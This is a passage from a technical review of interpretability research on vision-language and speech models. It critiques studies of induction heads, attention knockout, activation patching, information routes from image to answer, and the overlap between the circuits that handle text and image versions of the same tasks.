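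Whether the ablation damaged in-context learning is less clear. The model has to answer in speech, and heads that track repeated speech units may help it produce intelligible speech whether or not the prompt contains an example. Pouw and colleagues ablated heads only on prompts with examples. They could separate damage to in-context learning from damage to speech production by ablating the same heads while the model continues a recording, with no task to infer. They also never ablated the 25 shared heads alone, so the importance of the general-purpose heads is still a guess.

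They also did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) again finds that, in text models, ablating function-vector heads harms few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads does. Some of the speech heads could be acting as function-vector heads.

Two further observations are only suggestive. Performance was much worse when examples were spoken at double speed, perhaps because faster speech contains fewer repeated units to match, as Pouw and colleagues suspect. But a 25-millisecond sound recurs in many unrelated words, so matching a single unit is more like matching a letter than a name. Pouw and colleagues propose testing matches over longer spans. The original Llama-2-7B also generally scored higher than SpiritLM on random tokens, so training on speech may have weakened SpiritLM's induction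 heads.

### Heads that let stored knowledge override the image

A VLM shown a picture of a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are should answer "red". Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* that five models from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA and PaliGemma families did so in only 17.7% to 55.7% of such cases. In most of the errors, the model gave the colour in the picture.

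To find the heads involved, they kept the picture fixed and switched the question between the usual colour and the colour shown. They patched each head at the last token in both directions, using only examples where the model had answered both questions correctly (73 to 212 per model). They kept the 2.5% to 4.8% of heads whose effects lay more than two standard deviations out along the main axis of variation.

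That small share results mostly from the cut-off, which would select about 4.5% of heads if the effects followed a normal distribution. It also includes "suppressing" heads, which push against the patched answer. The "promoting" heads, which carry the answer across, make up only 1.6% to 3.8%.

The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the promoting heads changed the answer from the usual colour to the colour shown in 68% to 96% of cases, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the picture itself. Lietzow and colleagues did not remove random heads as a control. The questions about the picture partly compensate for this, because they show that the model could still name a colour after the same ablation on the same picture. Removing the suppressing heads, which are fewer, changed at most 19.2% of answers about the usual colour.

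Lietzow and colleagues projected the difference in each selected head's output between the two questions onto the vocabulary. For a few late heads, which they call writing heads, the colour shown was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. This almost never happened for most of the other selected heads, which they call routing heads, so vocabulary projection alone would have missed them.

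In the Qwen-VL and LLaVA models, the selected heads put 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, the selected heads' attention hardly changed, yet ablating just one of them in the 3B model flipped 58.7% of answers about the usual colour. A likely reason is that PaliGemma's image tokens can attend to the question, so a head may get different information from the same patch without shifting its attention.

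Lietzow and colleagues conclude that following the image is the default and that stored knowledge has to override it. The imbalance between the two routes depends partly on the method used to find the heads. When they searched for heads by changing the picture instead of the question, removing the promoting heads they found flipped up to 40.6% of answers about the picture. That maximum came from Qwen-VL 3B, where the same removal flipped only 1.4% of answers about the usual colour. So in some models, reading the colour from the image also depends on particular heads. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) had earlier identified some upper-layer heads that favour the image and others that favour stored knowledge.

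The mechanism extends beyond colours. On odd scenes such as a snowplow clearing sand, the same procedure found most of the same promoting heads. Removing the heads found on these scenes flipped 38% to 59% of knowledge-based answers and 4% to 14% of image-based ones. Each model was tested on only 17 to 33 examples, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

### How training with images changed a text circuit

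Training with images may also change how a model retrieves facts from plain text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models long lists of who lives where and who likes which food, then asked where the person who likes oranges lives. Average accuracy was 48.2% for Qwen3-8B and 63.5% for its vision-language counterpart. The gap was only 5.4 points in the Qwen2.5 generation and 0.2 in Qwen2.

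To study the cause, they trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on prompts like "red circle, green triangle; circle is item A, triangle is item B; red?", where the answer is A. Training used at most eight shapes. On longer lists, the text-only model averaged 37.2% accuracy. They then trained it with pictures in place of the first list, followed by more training on text, and its average accuracy on text rose to 69.5%.

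The text-only model matched "red" to "circle" by position rather than linking the two words directly, a method Buzeta and colleagues call positional binding. It marked both "red" in the question and "circle" in the second list with the position of their pair in the first list, then chose the item whose position matched that of "red". This works for the second pair or the fifth but fails at positions the model hasn't learned.

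After training on images, the model's representation of "circle" in the first list included the colour named just before it, and the model matched items by colour or shape instead of position. The paper calls this symbolic binding. Blocking attention from each shape to its colour in the first list had no effect in a text-only model but cut accuracy by 88 and 90 points in two image-trained models.

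They suggest that a model is less likely to count when it is given pictures, because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. But in the set-up they describe, each coloured shape has its own image and the images come in sequence, so the model could still count images. Pictures also show colour and shape together, and the model might learn to link them from that alone.

The experiment shows clearly which mechanism changed, but less clearly that images caused the change, because the model's earlier training could also explain it. Before the picture stage, the model trained on text padded with meaningless tokens and on a task of naming the shape that goes with a colour. Padding alone raised the text model's accuracy to 57.5%. The colour task directly rewards the link that symbolic binding needs, and none of the four models in the main comparison trained on that task without also training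 on pictures.

Swapping activations between prompts showed a shift in the same direction in the public Qwen models. The ratio of symbolic to positional effects rose from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen3 but only from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen2.5. Blocking individual connections took too much computation at that scale, so the circuit itself is established only in the small models.

### When a borrowed name is earned

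"Induction head" can mean either a head that scores above a threshold or one half of the two-head circuit. A high score on random tokens is indirect evidence that some earlier head supplies the information needed for a match, but it doesn't show which head or how.

Prefix matching also measures only half of what an induction head does, leaving out copying. Crosbie and Shutova defend using it alone, arguing that high prefix-matching scores are specific to induction heads, whereas many less relevant heads also copy. But Olsson and colleagues found some prefix-matching heads that lowered the logit of the token they attended to. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a score that included the head's output was better at identifying the training examples that promote induction than a score based only on attention.

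| Study | Name or mechanism | What the head writes | How the parts connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small text models | Induction heads | Tested | Tested in models without MLPs |
| Bi and colleagues | Visual heads | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pouw and colleagues | Speech induction heads | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Routing and writing heads | Supports "writing" | Not tested |
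| Buzeta and colleagues | Symbolic binding | Not tested head by head | Tested between tokens, in small models |

SpiritLM's heads are induction heads only in the behavioural sense, so "prefix-matching heads" would be a safer description. Copying would be easy to check because speech units have logits. One could test the circuit by patching the model's previous-token heads and checking whether the speech heads stop attending to the right units. The label "routing head" needs a similar test, because nobody has shown that those heads change what the writing heads do.

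Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, report an induction-style mechanism in small transformers that learn to classify items from labelled examples in two modalities. The mechanism copies the label of a matching example.

One of Buzeta and colleagues' circuits is even closer to the original induction circuit, although they describe it as symbolic binding. The model first adds the colour from the preceding word to its representation of "circle". At a later "red", it uses that colour to find "circle" and copies the shape. The induction circuit uses the same two steps to complete [A][B]…[A] → [B], and blocking either step in Buzeta and colleagues' circuit cut accuracy sharply. They traced the circuit on text prompts, so their result doesn't show that a model performs induction over image tokens.

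## Tracing which positions carry image information to the answer

Buzeta and colleagues tested their binding circuit by stopping certain words from attending to others. Researchers use the same intervention, called attention knockout, on whole groups of tokens to trace how image information reaches the last token, where a VLM predicts its answer. In the adapter design, there are two obvious routes: the last token can attend to the image tokens directly, or to question tokens that have already taken in image information. In 2024, researchers using knockouts found evidence mostly for the route through the question. In 2026, researchers who combined knockouts with patching found that a model can have both routes and switch to one when the other is blocked.

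### How attention knockout works

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the method to study how text models recall facts. It adds a mask $M$ to the attention formula. If the positions in a set $T$ should no longer read from those in a set $S$, then

$$A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j+M_{ij}\right),\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j>i,\text{ or if } i\in T \text{ and } j\in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

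The condition $j>i$ is the ordinary causal mask. The other condition removes all attention from $T$ to $S$ in every head of the chosen layers, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a dog with the question "Which animal is this?" and gives "dog" a probability of 0.80 (all numbers are invented). In one layer, the last token gives 0.5 of its attention to the image, 0.3 to the question and 0.2 to itself. When the analyst blocks its attention to the image, the other two weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4. If the probability of "dog" falls only to 0.76, a relative change of −5%, the last token apparently doesn't need to attend to the image directly. If blocking the question tokens' attention to the image lowers the probability to 0.20, a change of −75%, the information seems to travel through the question.

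Blocking attention in one layer can miss information that has already crossed in an earlier one. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and reduce it by blocking several neighbouring layers together, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. One of their prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". Stopping the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words ("is owned by") in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

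This result identifies a route between positions and the layers where the model relies on it. A circuit would also specify the components, but a knockout disables all heads in a layer together and doesn't test the MLPs. Geva and colleagues compared the MLPs with attention in a separate experiment. They set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the subject's last token to zero for ten layers, then projected that token's later state onto the vocabulary. The share of subject-related words among the top 50 fell by about 88% without the early MLP outputs and by less than 30% without the attention outputs.

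### From the image to the question to the last token

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied knockouts to four LLaVA models. They used six kinds of question about photographs, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, they blocked nine layers at a time and found this sequence:

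1. In roughly the first five layers, the question tokens take in information from the image. Blocking this cut the probability of the right answer by about 60% on average.
2. Around layer 10, the question tokens take in image information again. Blocking this cut the probability by about 21% for four kinds of question, and by less for questions that compare two objects or ask whether either is present.
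3. In the middle layers, the last token reads from the question. Blocking this cut the probability by up to about 30%.

Blocking the last token from attending to the image had little effect in any layer. (The paper's printed formula swaps the two sets of positions. Taken literally, it stops the image from attending to the later question, which the causal mask already prevents.)

To see what each of the first two steps transfers, Zhang and colleagues separated the image patches containing the objects in the question from the rest. The other patches accounted for most of the early drop, and the relevant patches accounted for most of the later one. The researchers concluded that the model first adds a general impression of the image to the question and then adds details of the relevant objects. The evidence for the second step is stronger, because the relevant patches had the larger effect even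 though they usually cover less of the picture. The larger effect of the other patches in the first step may partly reflect how many of them there are.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer answers. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs and blocked attention to the image from either the generated words or the words of the request. Another language model compared the objects in each new description with those in the original, and the researchers computed an F1 score from the matches, where 1 means identical lists. The score levelled off at about 0.8 because that model didn't always match objects consistently.

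When the generated words couldn't attend to the image, the score was 0.4. The words "describe the image" must therefore carry a fair amount of information about the picture, since the model had no other access to it. When the request words couldn't attend to the image, the score was 0, although the generated words could still attend to every image token. Kaduri and colleagues took this as further evidence that the model relies on a summary stored in the request. But the block may have put the request tokens into a state that the model never normally encounters, and so prevented it from producing a sensible description.

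They also varied the layer at which the blocks began. Blocks that began after layer 40 made almost no difference, and the score rose sharply as the starting point moved from layer 20 to layer 40. Most of the transfer from image to text therefore seems to happen in those 20 layers, about a quarter of the network. Kaduri and colleagues found that generated words also attend directly to the matching part of the image for fine details. This may explain why the direct route mattered for full descriptions but hardly at all for Zhang and colleagues' one-word answers.

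### Two routes to the same answer

Not all knockout studies agreed on the route through the question. Neo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that object recognition suffered when the last token couldn't read the image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, suspected that the answer depended on both the task and the intervention. They tested three tasks, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B:

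- Recognition, such as naming a shape or the thing a person is holding.
- Spatial relations, such as saying where one object is in relation to another.
- Localization, which here means saying in which part of the image an object is.

Each task had a synthetic version, with coloured shapes on a white background, and a version with mostly natural photographs. For patching, they kept the question and changed the image so that the right answer changed. For example, they replaced a square with a star in the same place, or flipped a photograph so that left became right. They then ran the model on the original image but replaced the states of all question tokens, in every layer, with those from a run on the changed image. In the shape example, the image tokens now indicated "square" and the question tokens "star", so the model's answer showed which it relied on.

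The next table compares this test with two others. In the second test, the model received random noise as its image, and its question tokens had the states from the original run. The last two columns show knockouts across all layers.

| Task and images | Answers that follow the question tokens | Accuracy with a noise image | Last token can't attend to image | Question can't attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
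| Recognition, synthetic | 0% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Recognition, natural | 3.3% | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations, synthetic | 98.0% | 100% | 0 | −10.5 |
| Relations, natural | 91.4% | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localization, synthetic | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Localization, natural | 89.9% | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

In the first row, every answer followed the image tokens when the two sources disagreed. Yet accuracy didn't change when the last token couldn't attend to the image, though an analyst would expect it to collapse. The noise test shows that the question tokens also held enough information to name the shape. The model uses that information only when it can't get any from the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues conclude that a knockout can show what a model could do, which may differ from what it does when nothing is blocked.

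The route also depends on the prompt. When the question listed the possible answers, recognition shifted towards the route through the question. Rewording the question without listing answers did not cause this shift. In the all-layer patching test, Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters used the same routes as the 4B model.

The result is limited because Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked the chat template's special tokens. Some of these tokens are between the question and the last token, and they could also carry image information. This may explain why stopping the last token from attending to the question reduced performance by only 1.5 points on natural spatial relations, although patching showed that the model relies on the question tokens for that task. When they blocked the last token's access to the image in the recognition task, the information may have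 travelled through the template tokens instead of the question.

The accuracy figures are also lenient. As with "Mary" and "John", they count the model as correct when it ranks the correct answer above the other permitted answers, even if its top choice is something else. In synthetic localization, the permitted answers were "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". With the noise image, the model scored 100%, although its top choice was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. Even with the normal image, its top choice was "center" in 184 cases.

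LLaVA-1.5-7B behaved differently under knockout. When its question tokens couldn't attend to the image, shape recognition fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same score as with no image. The last token could still attend to the image, so in this older model the direct route doesn't work on its own. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found in the LLaVA family.

Salazar and colleagues compare the second route with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and consider the effect stronger in VLMs because performance hardly drops. But GPT-2's logit difference also fell by only 5% without its ordinary name movers, and accuracy can stay at 100% while the logit difference shrinks, so the two effects may be similar in size. A clearer difference is that the backup heads act at the same position as the name movers, whereas the VLM gets the information from other positions. In both cases, an account that includes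 only the normal mechanism fails the completeness test.

### Drawing a box around an object

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, narrowed the analysis from routes to individual heads. They prompted LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B to list the objects in a photograph or to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. Their localization score is the share of boxes that overlap enough with the true box, averaged over lenient, medium and strict thresholds.

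In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing the tokens that cover the object, about 8% of the image tokens, with an average image token cut the localization score from 35.3% to 5.9%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 35.1%. Information about the object is therefore still mostly at the object's own positions when it enters the decoder, even though the encoder can mix information across patches.

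They then copied randomly chosen tokens from inside the object into the area around it, and the predicted boxes grew to match. They call this containerization, meaning that the model draws a box around any region filled with the object's tokens, regardless of their arrangement. Shuffling the tokens inside the object left LLaVA-1.5-7B's score at 35.3%, which supports this explanation for that model. The same shuffle cut InternVL's score from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the arrangement seems to matter a good deal in the stronger model.

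In the knockout experiments, they stopped all tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens, in groups of four layers. Performance fell most when they did this in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL. They then patched single attention heads, using 50 photographs and copies from which an image generator had removed the object. The heads with the largest effects were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL.

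Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that naming and locating an object depend on largely different heads. They also propose that the model identifies the object first, because ablating the heads most important for naming also lowered the localization score. The overlap between the two sets of heads weakens this argument. In the LLaVA models, the top ten heads for naming and the top ten for localization had only two in common, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B the top 50 for each task had 20 in common, far more than expected by chance. Ablating the naming heads therefore also removes many localization heads, which would harm localization whatever the order of the two steps. One could avoid this problem by ablating only the naming heads outside the localization set, as Yin and Steinhardt did to separate induction heads from function-vector heads.

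### Objects in video

Video adds frames, so the same object may occupy hundreds of tokens spread over time. In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced object tokens in video models with an average image token, much as in the localization study. In a video-trained LLaVA-NeXT model, replacing an average of 354 object tokens cut accuracy on open questions from 100% to 17.3%, while replacing 900 random tokens cut it only to 89.3%. The first drop is partly due to the choice of examples, because the researchers kept only those that the model got wrong when they masked the object.

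In a second test, they put the embedding of the object's name, such as "towel", at the positions of the object tokens. Accuracy recovered to 82.9%, and a wrong name lowered performance. They took this as a sign that the model reasons best with object representations close to language. A simpler explanation is possible for questions such as "Which object…", because the object's name may be the answer. In that case, the test puts the answer in the prompt and the model only has to copy it.

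*CircuitProbe* also projected the states of the object tokens onto the vocabulary, layer by layer, and found that the names of objects and actions became readable mainly in the middle to late layers. Amplifying attention heads in these layers that seemed to specialize in time improved scores on TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding, by up to 2.4 percentage points. The paper's name can mislead, because its two "circuits" are stages of the analysis. The token replacements find important input positions, and only the work on heads begins to identify the components that make up a circuit in the sense used for GPT-2 small.

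### When a safety verdict reaches the last token

Patching can also show when information arrives at a position. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which a small change to an image or a prompt makes the combination unsafe. For instance, the question "Can I cross the light now?" stays the same while the traffic signal changes. The models had to answer "Yes" for safe and "No" for unsafe.

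The researchers copied the residual stream from the safe run into the unsafe run one layer at a time, either at the image tokens of the edited region or at the last token. Recovery is again the share of the gap between the two runs that a patch closes. The gap here is the difference in the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

Patching the edited region worked in early layers and then lost its effect, while patching the last token worked only in later layers. The hand-over layer is defined as the first layer where patching the last token gives an average recovery above 0.5. Layers are numbered from zero.

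| Model | Decoder layers | Hand-over, prompt edits | Hand-over, image edits | Recovery one layer earlier and at hand-over, image edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 0.09, 0.51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 | 0.07, 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 0.39, 0.90 |

The hand-over comes about 70% of the way through the layers of Qwen and InternVL, and a little past the middle of Gemma. Patching in the opposite direction moved the hand-over by at most two layers.

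Some of this pattern is inevitable. After the final layer, the last token's state alone determines the answer, so patching it must give full recovery and patching an image token can have no effect. The informative results are where the change happens and how abrupt it is. The image results also come only from the pairs each model judged correctly, which were 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 for the three models. In 46 of the 60 pairs, the image generator had also changed pixels outside the intended region.

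For some layers, the information must be mainly somewhere other than the edited region or the last token, although "hand-over" suggests that it passes straight from one to the other. Patching the region had almost no effect by the time patching the last token became strongly effective. The researchers also patched the most relevant word of the prompt and found only small effects. They point out that a weak effect at one position doesn't rule out information spread over several. A route through many question tokens would fit these results, and patching all of those tokens together would test it.

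The last token's state at the hand-over also predicted the model's own verdict better than it predicted the correct one. A safety verdict read from that state therefore shows what the model is about to answer, which may be wrong.

### Reading a null result

If a knockout has no effect, the model can answer without the blocked route, but it may still use that route when it is open. If a patch has no effect, the patched states may still carry information that both inputs share. The two methods therefore work best together, on the same route and the same examples. The examples in the table come from Salazar and colleagues.

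| Patching | Knockout | Likely reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Lowers accuracy | The model uses the route and can't fully replace it | Question tokens, natural spatial relations, Qwen3-VL-4B |
| Changes the answer | No effect | The model uses the route but has a substitute | Image to last token, recognition, Qwen3-VL-4B |
| No effect | Lowers accuracy | The route carries something common to both inputs, or the block disrupts the model | Question tokens, shape recognition, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
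| No effect | No effect | The model shows no sign of using the route for this contrast, but may hold it in reserve | Question tokens, shape recognition, Qwen3-VL-4B |

Before accepting a null result from patching, the analyst should patch related positions together, include the template tokens, and try several layers. If a knockout gives a null result, the analyst should check whether the logit difference fell even though accuracy didn't, and whether the information crossed in layers that weren't blocked. If another route has taken over, the analyst can look for it by repeating the patching with the block in place, much as Wang and colleagues did to find the backup name movers.

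## Comparing the circuits for one task given as text and as an image

A VLM can answer from the image tokens directly or from question tokens that already contain information from the image, but knowing the route isn't enough to identify the heads and neurons involved. If these are the same ones that answer the question when the data is given as text, researchers could reuse much of what they know about text circuits. Nikankin and colleagues compared the text and image circuits on five tasks and found that their components were mostly different, although some of the differing components were interchangeable.

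### Two text tasks that share most of their heads

The precedent for this comparison is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared GPT-2 medium's circuits for two text tasks, the indirect-object task and Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to copy one of several candidates from earlier in the prompt.

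Path patching showed similar steps in the Colored Objects and indirect-object circuits. In Colored Objects, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. Content-gatherer heads carry this information to the last token, and mover heads copy "blue". In the indirect-object circuit, inhibition heads take the place of the content gatherers and steer the mover heads away from the wrong word.

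Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover were only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of this size would share about two. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the circuit for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" has essentially no heads in common with the indirect-object circuit.

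Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads work together the same way in both tasks. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, the mover heads attended less to those colours and accuracy rose to 93.7%. This shows that the mover heads respond to inhibition in both tasks, though the intervention isn't a practical repair because it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

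Other studies of text models have found both reuse and differences. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should not assume either in a new setting.

### One question about a text or a picture

Nikankin and colleagues wrote two versions of each task, one with the data as text and one with it as an image. The table lists each model's accuracy on text first, then on images.

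| Task | Text data | Image data | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Seven words, such as "book tree book cup…" | A generated picture of objects | 79.3%, 70.9% | 49.3%, 66.1% | 89.3%, 73.4% |
| Arithmetic | A calculation such as "56 + 14" | The calculation printed on white | 99.2%, 67.6% | 25.7%, 22.7% | 99.0%, 87.5% |
| Spatial ordering | The colours of four objects in a row | A rendered scene with the objects | 86.8%, 74.2% | 77.4%, 80.6% | 76.1%, 46.0% |
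| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph | 73.5%, 68.1% | 83.4%, 45.0% | 80.7%, 66.5% |
| Sentiment | A short description of a scene | A picture generated from a description | 97.4%, 92.6% | 98.3%, 69.7% | 98.7%, 92.6% |

The models usually did better on text, though Pixtral did better on images in counting and spatial ordering. Part of the gap comes from differences between the text and image versions of the tasks. The text version of spatial ordering lists the colours in order, so a model asked about the third object only has to find the third colour. With the image, it has to find and order the objects first.

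Every answer was a single word or number. All prompts for a task followed a template in which each position always held the same kind of token, and the researchers discarded prompts that didn't fit. If an answer had several digits, they scored each component only by its effect on the first digit. These restrictions are common in circuit studies, but they leave open whether the results hold for longer answers or freely worded questions.

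Each circuit was divided into three parts. The data part contains the components at the positions of the text or image, and the query part contains those at the positions of the question. The generation part contains those at the last position, where the model predicts the answer.

The query and generation positions are easy to match because both versions of the task end with nearly the same words. At the data positions, no word corresponds to a single image patch, so the researchers compared only the layer and index of each head or neuron.

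Each circuit is the smallest that passed 80% faithfulness. The circuits contain on average 7% of components for text and 15% for images according to the paper's main text, but about 5% and 13% according to its appendix. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the larger image circuits to the number of image tokens, each of which needs its own components. This explains why an image circuit has more components, but not why it has a larger percentage of the total, if the total also counts each component once per position.

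### Measuring overlap

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Large circuits share some components by chance, so the researchers also computed the IoU of random circuits of the same sizes and corrected for it:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|C_T\cap C_I|}{|C_T\cup C_I|},\qquad \mathrm{NIoU}=\frac{\mathrm{IoU}-\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{rand}}}{1-\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{rand}}}.$$

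Here $C_T$ is the text circuit and $C_I$ the image circuit. Suppose there are 1,000 possible components at the query positions. The text circuit contains 100 of them, the image circuit contains 200, and 60 are in both. The union has 240 components, so the IoU is 60/240, or 0.25. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 20 components, with a union of 280 and an IoU of 0.07. The corrected score is (0.25 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or 0.19.

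Nikankin and colleagues calculated the score separately for heads and neurons and averaged the two, because there are far more neurons than heads. Across models and tasks, the corrected overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% on average at the query positions and 38% at the last position. The low overlap at the query positions is surprising because the model reads almost the same question in both versions.

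A corrected score of zero means that the circuits overlap no more than random ones would, so they may still share components. The score cannot reach 1 when the circuits differ in size. In the example, it would be only 0.46 even if the image circuit contained all 100 text components. The image circuits were usually larger than the text circuits, so 38% may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

*Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports an IoU of 0.20 to 0.30 between most pairs of circuits for different text tasks, and up to 0.42 for closely related ones. By that standard, 12% is low for two versions of one task. The comparison is rough, though, because that study used another method to find its circuits and may not have corrected its figures for chance.

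Nikankin and colleagues compared their circuits only with random ones. A better standard would be the overlap between two circuits found from different samples of prompts for the same task in the same format. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on one text task can return different but interchangeable edges. If two samples of text prompts also gave query parts with low overlap, much of the difference between text and images would come from the search.

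Measured overlap also depends on how components are selected. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text model Qwen2.5-Math-7B shared 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons (74.5%) that were active in either model on reasoning tasks. This is compatible with the low overlap between text and image circuits because the comparison includes active neurons whether or not they affect the answer, and it is between two models rather than two kinds of input to the same model.

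### Swapping parts of the circuits

Circuits with different components can still do the same job. Researchers had tested this in text models by running the circuit for one task on another task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, for instance, found that the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a country's capital each worked well on the other's task. Nikankin and colleagues swapped only one part of the circuit at a time.

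A swap doesn't move activations from an image prompt to a text prompt. It changes the list of components that keep their normal activations while the researchers ablate the rest. To swap the query parts, the researchers ran a text prompt with the text circuit's list at the data and last positions and the image circuit's list at the query positions. With superscripts for the three parts, the faithfulness of this mixture is

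$$F_{\text{swap}}=F\left(C_T^{D}\cup C_I^{Q}\cup C_T^{G}\right).$$

They did the same in the other direction and averaged the results. They then rescaled the score so that 0 is the faithfulness with random components in the swapped part, and 1 is that of the original circuit:

$$S=\frac{F_{\text{swap}}-F_{\text{rand}}}{F_{\text{own}}-F_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Suppose the text circuit has a faithfulness of 0.84, the mixture 0.79, and a version with random query components 0.30. Then $S$ is (0.79 − 0.30)/(0.84 − 0.30), or about 0.91. But if random components gave 0.80, the same mixture would score −0.25. The choice of query components would hardly affect faithfulness, and the score would magnify a trivial difference. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), which compares text tasks with similar measures, warns that small gaps can inflate scores.

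Swapping the query or generation parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it to about the level of random components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the text and image circuits use different components throughout, and that these components perform the same functions when processing the question and producing the answer but entirely different functions when processing the data.

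The first conclusion is plausible, but IoU counts every component equally, and a few components may have most of the effect. If those few are among the 12% that both query parts share, the swap would succeed even if the other components do nothing similar. Running the swap with only the shared components, and then with only the others, would test this explanation. A swap can also score well because the borrowed list leaves out components that work against the right answer, a limitation that *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) acknowledges for tests across tasks.

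At the last position, the model also has to produce the same kind of answer in both versions, such as a number or a colour. Components that turn a result into a number word would work in both versions even if the model reached that result differently.

The data swap is harder to interpret because it ignores position. The researchers treated each borrowed component as active at all data positions, so it was available wherever the other prompt needed it. This should make the swap easier, which suggests the failure is real. A useful control would remove the positions from the text circuit's own data part and run it on text. If faithfulness stayed high, the loss of positions couldn't explain the failure.

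### Moving late image representations to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap mainly to the difference in data processing. The swaps alone can't establish this, because two entirely different mechanisms can be equally accurate. So the researchers looked for a way to change how the model processes the image.

The paper first compares image tokens with text tokens at each layer, taking each image token's cosine similarity to the most similar token in the matching text and averaging these values over the image. The similarity rose with depth, but it became high only after later positions had already received much of the image information. The paper doesn't report the same measurement for mismatched texts. If similarity to an unrelated text rose just as much, the rise would not show that the model had identified what the image contains.

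Their remedy was back-patching, which others had used on text questions that require two steps of recall. The analyst runs the model on a prompt and saves the states of all image tokens at a late layer, then runs the same prompt again and inserts those states at an earlier layer. The question tokens can then attend to a version of the image that would normally have come too late. The researchers patched one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time.

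Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which reportedly closes about 32% of the gap between images and text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, and without that result the average would be about 3.7. On factual recall, the three models gained only 0.3 to 2.4 points, although Pixtral's gap there was more than 38 points. It's unclear how the 32% accounts for the two tasks in which Pixtral was already better on images than on text.

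They then tested the method on 3,000 questions per model from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma 3. If these gains are reliable, the method also helps beyond the five tasks.

### What the gains can show

The main doubt is about how the researchers chose the layers. They tried many combinations of source layer, destination layer and window size, and reported the best one for each model and task. For Gemma 3, which has 48 layers, the range they describe allows about 1,700 combinations. Some of the best settings fall outside that range, such as moving layer 11 to layer 7 in Qwen2-VL, so they seem to have searched more widely than they describe.

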